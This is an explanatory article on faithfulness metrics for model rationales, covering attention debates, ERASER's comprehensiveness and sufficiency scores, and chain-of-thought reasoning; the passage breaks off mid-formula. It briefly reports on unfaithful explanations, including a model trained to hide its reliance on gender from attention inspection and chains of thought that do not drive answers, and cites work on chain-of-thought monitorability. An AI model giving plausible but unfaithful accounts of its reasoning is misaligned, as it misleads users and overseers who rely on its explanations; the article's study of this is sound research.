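# Faithfulness metrics for rationales in natural language processing, and their use on chain-of-thought reasoning

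## What are rationales, and which models gave them?

In natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, a rationale is the reason or reasons given for a single prediction of a model. Some rationales are words highlighted in the text that the model read, and others are a sentence or two of explanation. In 2007, researchers began to collect rationales from people as training material, and within a decade they had models that produced their own. Rationales are of interest because a neural network can predict accurately and still give little sign of how it got there, which is a problem for anyone who has to act on the prediction or repair the model. A rationale helps with this only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model relied on. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the rationale. The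 same problem has come up again with large language models, which write out reasoning before they answer.

Most models in the older work are text classifiers, which assign a probability to each label on a fixed list, with the probabilities adding up to one. The label with the highest probability is the predicted class. A sentiment classifier might give a film review 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive", so its predicted class is "negative". In *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets with human-marked rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) write the probability that model $m$ gives to the predicted class $j$ on input $x$ as $m(x)_j$. People who write rationales for a dataset justify the correct label, whereas a model's rationale should explain the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

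### Highlighted words and written reasons

An extractive rationale contains only words, phrases or sentences taken from the input. A free-text rationale can use other words and include facts that are not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found these two kinds plus a smaller group of "structured" explanations, such as chains of facts that annotators had to assemble under set rules. Some papers call extractive rationales "highlights" or "evidence", and free-text rationales "natural language explanations".

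Sentiment classification is the simplest case. In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and is "not going to waste any more words on it", so the label is negative. A minimal extractive rationale is the phrase "extraordinarily horrendous", and a fuller one adds "waste any more words on it". A free-text rationale might be "The reviewer thinks the film is too bad to deserve a longer review." The free-text rationale adds very little here because all the evidence is in the review.

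Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". This is a contradiction, and the natural words to highlight are the ones that conflict, "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". A crowd worker's written rationale explains why they conflict: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

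Highlights are even less useful for commonsense questions. One question from Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". An extractive rationale can point to little more than "hamburger with friends". The written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The question doesn't contain that link between friends and fun, which is why Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that tasks of this sort need free text.

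Three datasets of written explanations recur in the literature. The first, e-SNLI, adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI to go with existing image captions. To build e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues had workers highlight the words they thought essential to the label, then write an explanation that reused at least half of those words.

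CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) adds human rationales to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. For each question in the training and development sets (7,610 and 950 questions in the first version), one worker saw the correct option, highlighted words in the question and wrote a brief reason for the answer.

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents ComVE, a dataset built for a competition. Each of its 11,997 items pairs a sensible statement with a nonsensical one, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". Competing systems had to identify the nonsensical statement, choose the correct reason it made no sense from three options, and write a reason themselves. The organisers compared the written reasons with human ones, such as "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge".

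Human-written explanations are an imperfect standard. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 e-SNLI explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for entailment pairs, where workers often gave only part of the argument.

### Scoring words after the fact

A dataset of human reasons records what people found relevant and is silent on what a given classifier used. For that, researchers took a trained classifier and computed a score for each input word after the prediction. Three ways of doing so dominate:

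- Attention weights are numbers that many networks compute in order to decide how much each word's internal representation contributes to a combined one, and the analyst reads a large weight as a sign of importance.
- Gradient methods differentiate the score of the predicted class with respect to the vector that stands for each word, which tells the analyst how strongly a small change in that word would move the score.
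- LIME deletes random subsets of the words, records the classifier's probability each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights are the word scores.

Whichever method supplies the scores, the few highest-scoring words serve as an extractive rationale. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) was an early paper to use gradients for this purpose. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. Its best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the "Atheism" class. A reader wouldn't give these words as reasons, but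 a developer needs to know that the classifier relies on them.

Attention weights took no extra computation to obtain, since the network already produces them. But Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, gave a reason for these problems. An attention weight applies at one point in the computation, and by then each word's representation may already include information from the words around it. Methods meant to find the important words were thus picking out different ones, and researchers needed a way to choose between them.

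### From training data to model output

In 2007, a rationale was something people gave to a model. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used rationales in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007) to help classifiers learn from fewer examples. One of them highlighted phrases that gave reasons to see or avoid the film in 1,800 film reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. The researchers then made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copies. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Deleting rationales was later used to test faithfulness, although Zaidan and colleagues were not trying to explain the classifier.

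They also ran into a weakness of highlights, which show where the evidence is but not which verdict it supports. When two of the authors independently labelled the same reviews, four phrases that one had marked as supporting a positive verdict overlapped with phrases the other had marked as supporting a negative one. One was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together."

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to choose its own rationales, with no human highlights to learn from. One part of the system selects words from the text, and another makes a prediction from only those words. For a review that gave a beer five stars for appearance, the desired rationale was a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Of the words the system selected for appearance, 96% were in sentences that people had tagged as being about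 appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention. This is good evidence that the rationales were plausible.

Written rationales from neural models came into wider use with e-SNLI in 2018, when Camburu and colleagues tried generating them both after and before the label. Their first network predicted a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was almost unchanged (83.96%, against 84.01% without explanations), but in a hand check of 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations for correct labels were themselves correct. In the second design, one network wrote the explanation first, and a separate network inferred the label from that explanation without seeing the sentence pair. Accuracy fell to just under 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the better version.

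Rajani and colleagues called explaining before answering "reasoning" and explaining after answering "rationalization". For reasoning, a language model wrote an explanation from the question and the options, and a classifier then read it together with the question. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. Even so, free-text rationales usually came from a single model that learned to output a label and a rationale together, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues in 2020. Such a model can learn to predict labels and write rationales well without the two tasks having much to do with each other.

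### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. The term comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, although a survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), lists an earlier use of intermediate computations under the name "scratchpads". Wei, Wang and colleagues' method required no training. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the working written out between each question and answer, and the model then wrote out its working for a new problem. In one example, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model answered 27 when the solved problems in the prompt gave only questions and answers. When they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The largest GPT and PaLM models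 more than doubled their success rate on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit; they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA, the question set behind CoS-E, and their chains of thought for it closely resemble older rationales like those CoS-E workers wrote. One worked example asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are. In the chain of thought, the answer must be a place with a lot of people, which rules out race tracks, deserts, apartments and roadblocks.

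The chain differs from most earlier written rationales in its position: it comes before the answer, where explanations had typically come after. It differs also in its use, because the model reads it when answering. A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has written so far is part of its input for the next piece. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer and $r$ for a rationale, the answer-first arrangement has the probability

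$$p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y),$$

and the rationale is absent from the term that settles the answer. For a chain of thought $t$, the factorisation, as *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable models for radio networks, sets it out, is

$$p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, t).$$

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so deleting or rewriting the chain of thought may change the answer. Editing a rationale of the older kind does not affect the answer, because the model has already given it. In the explain-first systems of 2018 and 2019, the answer could also depend on the explanation, but a second model read the explanation.

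Wei and colleagues tested whether the order of the chain and the answer mattered. When the model wrote its chain after the answer, it was about as accurate as with no chain. Having it write dots before the answer did no better.

A model may not need its chain of thought to reach an answer, but an incorrect chain can still mislead it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset. Replacing it with an incorrect chain changed more than half of every model's answers on a task of spotting anachronisms, even though that was the task where the models needed a chain least.

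Those experiments used short questions that the models could mostly answer outright. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act or answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reinforcement-learning phase of this training rewards the final answer and does not directly supervise the chain, which improves only so far as it leads to better answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes current reasoning models as using the chain extensively for computation that has to proceed step by step. Researchers still collect answer-first rationales as well. The experiments in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) use one prompt to ask question-answering models for an answer followed by a short explanation, and another to ask for a chain of thought.

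## Why is a convincing rationale not always a faithful one?

A rationale can convince people because it gives a good reason for a prediction, even when the model made the prediction for some other reason. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) uses two extreme cases to show that an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody would find it convincing. If researchers asked people which words had mattered to their own decision and presented the answer as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

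The usual source for the distinction between convincing and faithful rationales is an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). It credits the distinction partly to Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), which separated "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as their form allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Herman worried that because people trust models that match their expectations, explanations will score well in user studies for agreeing with users, even when the users are wrong. Researchers then copy the methods that scored best. The two properties were still easy to confuse in 2019, when *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* reported an apparent consensus that good explanations overlap with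 human intuitions.

Jacovi and Goldberg use recidivism prediction to show the danger of trusting a convincing explanation. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this could happen. Researchers trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased.

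An implausible rationale is no easier to interpret. If an explanation highlights "the" and "a" in a film review, either the explanation is wrong or the classifier really does rely on those words. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. A faithful rationale for one of those answers might well leave out the question, and so would probably look absurd.

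### Rules for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed five guidelines. The most general is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, since many papers named neither or mixed the two.

They also rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They can only report whether it convinces them, which is plausibility.

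A test of faithfulness also shouldn't use human-provided correct labels. A method should be able to explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one, and a test that depends on the right answer brings in people's views of what the model should have done. The same reasoning counts against scoring a rationale by its overlap with words that people highlighted.

Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth guideline is that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", that claim needs the same testing as any other explanation. They cite attention as a warning, because researchers had assumed it was inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this.

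The last guideline is that researchers should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation's help, because an unfaithful explanation can still improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that displays a heat map, in which colour marks how important each word supposedly was. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps more, so they accept more of the correct predictions and do better at their task. They benefit because the plausible heat maps accompany correct predictions, even though none of the heat maps reflects how the model reached its decision.

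Poor results with people also don't show that a rationale is unfaithful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether showing people attention weights increased their trust and reliance, using only tasks where the weights agreed well with other measures of word importance. They concluded from the results that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Their results are evidence about how useful attention is to people, but leave open whether the weights were faithful.

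In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) went further and called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was right. A system built to be persuasive will also be persuasive when it is wrong.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

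If people cannot judge faithfulness, researchers have to test it indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed such tests and found that each paper checked for the properties its authors believed a good explanation should have. They also found that the tests rested on three assumptions, which they presented for discussion without endorsing.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Lyu and colleagues object that different procedures can produce identical outputs. For example, two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list through different steps, so faithful explanations of them should differ.

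A second, safer corollary of the model assumption is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model it explains. It relies only on the other half of the "if and only if", that the same reasoning gives the same predictions, which is hard to dispute. The corollary works best when the explanation can make predictions itself, as a short list of rules can. Otherwise a person or another model has to turn the explanation into a prediction, and a mismatch may come from an error in that step.

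**The prediction assumption** is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs that differ only in fur length. A classifier could recognise one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears.

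Ju and colleagues showed that something like this happens with text. They used a select-then-predict model, which, like Lei and colleagues' system, predicts from the selected words alone, so a change in the selection suggests a change in reasoning. They then searched for rewordings that kept a sentence's meaning and predicted label but changed the selected words as much as possible. On a sentiment task, rewording 10% of the words produced a selection with no words in common with the original for 31.8% of sentences, and rewording 20% did so for 50.5%. These figures don't measure how often ordinary rewording has this effect, because the researchers were searching for such cases. They do show that a matching label is weak evidence of matching reasoning, particularly with two classes, where random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. Lyu and colleagues advise against using this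 kind of test to measure faithfulness, though *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists it as a faithfulness measure.

**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers who accept it can test a heat map by erasure. Deleting the highest-scoring words should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-scoring ones should not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are formal versions of this test.

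Words often do not contribute independently to a prediction, however. In "not good", the effect of "good" depends on "not". If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either would be enough for a negative prediction, deleting one may not change the prediction even though the classifier used both. Deletion can also leave a sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, and this too can change its prediction.

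### The dispute over attention

The debate over attention weights shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their experiments used a recurrent network, which reads a text in order, so its representation of each word also carries information about neighbouring words.

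They compared attention with other measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradient scores averaged 0.37. It was about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately. They did not treat gradients as the truth, and they admitted that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective.

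They then altered the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one review, the original weights emphasised "waste", in "what a waste of time", and the output was 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights among the words at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A targeted search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. In its simplest form, the search starts from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ and looks for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ that solve

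$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}[\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha),\hat y(x,\hat\alpha)]\le\epsilon .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different the two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities $\hat y$. For classification, $\epsilon$ was 0.01. Jain and Wallace often found weights that differed by close to the maximum. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

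This argument relies on the prediction assumption, under which the same input and output should have only one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention may offer one explanation without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace searched separately for each review, with perhaps 179 weights to adjust, so it was unsurprising that another combination gave the same output. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights.

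They proposed several tests of their own. In one, they set all the attention weights equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets this made almost no difference (on one of them, an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.960 against 0.964), so they dropped those datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another, they trained the same network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. In a task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes, it already varied a good deal for patients without the disease.

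The test closest to Jain and Wallace's was to train a whole second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions with different attention. For each example, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original network, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. On IMDb, one adversary scored an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed by an average JSD of 0.615. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the search over individual reviews had exaggerated how easily this happens.

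They also checked whether the weights were of any use outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, and supplied the weights for combining the words. Its F1 scores were as follows:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
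| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three datasets and effectively tied with the adversary's on the fourth. Ordinary attention therefore contains information about which words matter to the task.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that this reply relies more on the model assumption, that two networks that make the same predictions ought to have the same explanation. But the sorting-algorithm problem applies here too. The adversary is a different network and may combine the words differently, in which case its attention should look different. Likewise, the altered weights in Jain and Wallace's search change the computation that leads to the output. Their shuffling result is harder to explain away. A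 large weight on "waste" can hardly be why the network called the review negative if the weight can go to almost any other word without affecting the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness, and that people looking for a single faithful explanation in attention should be cautious. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that fail to obey instructions not to use a particular word. Attention to that word in the instruction was nearly the same whether the model failed (0.011) or complied (0.012). The paper is similarly cautious, treating attention as a sign of how information is routed, which need not show what information the model uses.

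### Degrees of faithfulness

By 2020 a series of papers like these had each shown by counterexample that some method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because a counterexample could always be found. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means the two will differ on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and asked for a graded notion of faithfulness under which a method can be faithful enough to be useful.

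Their argument from lost information is weaker than it seems. A rationale that names three of the ten words a classifier used is incomplete, but it may still be right about those three. There is a good practical case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, though, and the attention results support it. A yes-or-no verdict on attention would have to cover both the recurrent network and the simpler one, where attention agreed with gradients much more. It would also leave out the exception in the diabetes task, where Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights did change the prediction for patients who had the disease. They suggested that a few words in the notes were decisive in those cases.

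Jacovi and Goldberg suggested two ways of grading faithfulness. One is by model and task, so that a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other is by region of the input space, down to a single input. The judge in the recidivism example needs the second, because a high average over thousands of defendants is little help if the explanation for the defendant before them is unfaithful.

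They left the formal definition of a graded measure to others. Such a measure still needs a sound test, because a score between 0 and 1 based on erasure will be misleading if erasure gives misleading results. Their follow-up paper moved towards a definition by requiring a faithful explanation to give accurate causal information about how the model reached its decision. Later work has tried other scales, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, measures how much an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour.

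### What can a metric be checked against?

If, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot recognise a faithful explanation and no dataset of correct ones exists, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a faithfulness metric works.

Checking one explanation method against another does not solve the problem because, as Ju and colleagues point out, an erasure metric is itself a way of scoring words. Deleting one word and recording the fall in probability is the leave-one-out method, so under that metric other methods score better the more they resemble it. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on the same sentiment classifier, using the average fall in the predicted class's probability after they altered the text, and each method came first under a different kind of alteration. Leave-one-out won when the metric deleted the most important words (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466). A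 method that substitutes likely alternatives for a word won when the metric substituted words too. The third method, which scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence, won when the metric blanked out the unimportant words.

Necessary conditions for faithfulness are more helpful. Lyu and colleagues accept, for example, that randomising a model's weights should change its explanations. An explanation method that fails this check is unfaithful, but one that passes may be unfaithful in some other way. Researchers can also check whether a metric scores randomly generated explanations below others. This catches very poor metrics, but testing whether a metric can rank two reasonable explanations requires already knowing which is more faithful.

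The best answer is to build models whose reasons are known in advance. If researchers assign labels to reviews at random, then change every article to "the" in the positive ones and "a" in the negative ones, any classifier that beats chance must be using the articles. This is an exception to Jacovi and Goldberg's statement that supervision for faithfulness is unobtainable. It also follows their rule against human judgement, because the researchers rely on how they built the data rather than on what looks convincing. But such a model is much simpler than the ones people want explained. Lyu and colleagues count passing this kind of test as another necessary condition for faithfulness, and recommend using several kinds of test together.

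*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks or models.

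## How do comprehensiveness and sufficiency score a rationale?

Before 2019, researchers who built models with rationales mostly chose their own datasets and measures, which made their methods hard to compare. To fix this, DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark that puts seven existing datasets in a common format with a standard set of scores. They modelled it on GLUE, which had helped speed up work on language understanding. They were cautious about the scores, preferring the term "results board" to "leaderboard", favouring no single score, and describing the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the two faithfulness scores in ERASER, and both have since become standard.

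### Seven datasets with human rationales

Every item in ERASER has an input, a correct label, and the words or sentences that people marked as supporting the label. Lengths are in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

| Dataset | What the model decides | Items | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,889 | 4,761 |
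| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 10,661 | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,091 | 303 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 10,917 | 28 |
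| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,939 | 16 |

The film reviews show why some of the data needed more work. Zaidan and colleagues highlighted them in 2007 as training material, so a few good phrases per review were enough. They told annotators in their guidelines, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Four people who followed similar instructions each averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review.

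Incomplete marks can distort a benchmark's scores. If people marked only half of the evidence in a review, a model could find that half, miss the rest and still get full recall. It could also be penalized for highlighting a good phrase that the annotator had skipped. DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive marks on part of the data. Two fluent English speakers marked all 200 film reviews in the test set, taking about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, which took 31 minutes each on average, and three crowd workers marked each of 199 BoolQ articles. The original marks covered about 7% of the text in the validation reviews, compared with 19% in a set of 50 reviews with exhaustive marks.

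DeYoung and colleagues considered the other four datasets more or less complete already. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, disagreed about FEVER, where a rationale is a single continuous passage that may leave out relevant text elsewhere.

Annotators agreed fairly well about what to mark. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER. Some of that agreement comes from the instructions. In e-SNLI, for example, when the label was "neutral", annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis. If a model relied on the premise for such a pair, its rationale would differ from the human one even if it accurately described what the model did.

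### From deleted phrases to two scores

DeYoung and colleagues credit two earlier papers for the ideas behind their faithfulness scores. The idea of deleting the evidence comes from Zaidan and colleagues, who removed a highlighted phrase from a review to make what they called a "contrast example". They also found that an ordinary classifier did much worse when trained on reviews with all the highlighted phrases removed, which suggests that the phrases contained most of the usable evidence. It did even worse when trained on only the highlighted phrases, so the phrases were not enough by themselves.

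The names come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, who were working on select-then-predict models. Let $X$ be the text, $R$ the words that the model selects, $R^c$ the words it leaves out, and $Y$ the label. Their conditions for a good rationale include

$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)\qquad\text{(sufficiency)}$$

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid R)+h\qquad\text{(comprehensiveness)}$$

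where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $h$ is a constant. Sufficiency means that the selected words predict the label as well as the whole text does. Comprehensiveness means that the leftover words predict it less well than the selected ones. They added a condition of compactness, which limits the number of words and of separate segments, because otherwise the whole text would count as a sufficient rationale.

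Yu and colleagues showed that compactness and sufficiency are not enough without comprehensiveness. For example, a system could select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. A predictor can learn to read the label from the word's position, so the one-word rationale is compact and sufficient, but it explains nothing. The comprehensiveness condition rules it out because the label can be predicted just as well from the remaining text, which still contains all the real evidence.

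ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, turned these conditions into scores for an existing model. Yu and colleagues had defined the conditions in terms of the correct label, and they trained one predictor on the selected words and another on the remaining words. ERASER uses the original model throughout and looks at the class that model predicted, whether or not it was correct. This takes much less computation because it involves no retraining, and it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness shouldn't use correct labels. The disadvantage is that the model has to read texts with pieces missing, which are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data.

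For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and a predicted class $j$, the scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. Both are falls in the probability of the predicted class. Deleting a faithful rationale should cause a large fall, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Keeping only the rationale should cause almost none, so lower sufficiency is better. This makes "sufficiency" a confusing name, since a rationale with a sufficiency of 0.9 is very insufficient. Carton and colleagues reverse the scale by subtracting the fall from 1, which turns a fall of 0.02 into a sufficiency of 0.98. Anyone who compares numbers from different papers has to check which version each one uses.

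Both scores can in principle range from −1 to 1, but the model's original confidence sets tighter limits. If its confidence on the full text is 0.95, both scores must fall between −0.05 and 0.95. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale, so the deleted words probably counted against the prediction, or at least were not the reason for it.

Negative sufficiency is harder to interpret. It means that the model is more confident from the rationale alone than from the whole text. Suppose a mixed review gets 0.70 for "positive" and its rationale, which contains only the praise, gets 0.99. Sufficiency is −0.29, which is an excellent score if lower is better, even though the rationale makes the model look more certain than it was. Carton and colleagues count negative values as zero. ferret, a software toolkit that computes these scores, lists 0 as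 the best value but still treats lower as better.

### Two phrases that say the same thing

An invented example shows how the two scores can come apart. A film review contains two equally strong positive phrases, "a joy from start to finish" and "the funniest film of the year". A sentiment classifier gives these probabilities for "positive":

| Text that the classifier reads (invented example) | Probability of "positive" |
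|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.95 |
| The review without "a joy from start to finish" | 0.90 |
| Only "a joy from start to finish" | 0.93 |
| The review without either phrase | 0.30 |

If the rationale is "a joy from start to finish", its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. The sufficiency is very good because this phrase alone is nearly enough for the prediction. The comprehensiveness is very poor because the other phrase is still in the review and supports the same prediction. A rationale with both phrases has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

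DeYoung and colleagues write that a low comprehensiveness score suggests that the rationale did not influence the prediction. This inference fails when the evidence is redundant, because the classifier may have used both phrases, and the small fall in predicted probability shows only that it did not need both. Comprehensiveness is better understood as a measure of whether the rationale is complete, so 0.05 is a fair score for a rationale that left out half of the evidence.

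The example also violates the linearity assumption. Deleting either phrase alone lowers the predicted probability by 0.05, but deleting both lowers it by 0.65, far more than the sum of 0.10. A method that scores words by deleting them one at a time would give both phrases low scores, and might rank them below a less important word that has no substitute.

Carton and colleagues found a real case in a dataset for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. One comment contained two attacks, but the annotator marked only one. On their reversed scale, the human rationale had a sufficiency of 1.0, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of just 0.001.

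A good sufficiency score with a poor comprehensiveness score does not always indicate redundancy. Another comment in the same dataset was harmless ("makes sense . have a good one ."), so the annotator highlighted nothing, and the empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. The classifier predicts "no attack" by default, even for an empty text, so an empty rationale appears sufficient.

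To separate the two cases, Carton and colleagues measured how far the probability falls when the model reads nothing at all, which they call the null difference, and rescaled both scores by it. Comprehensiveness becomes

$$\frac{m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j-m(\varnothing)_j}$$

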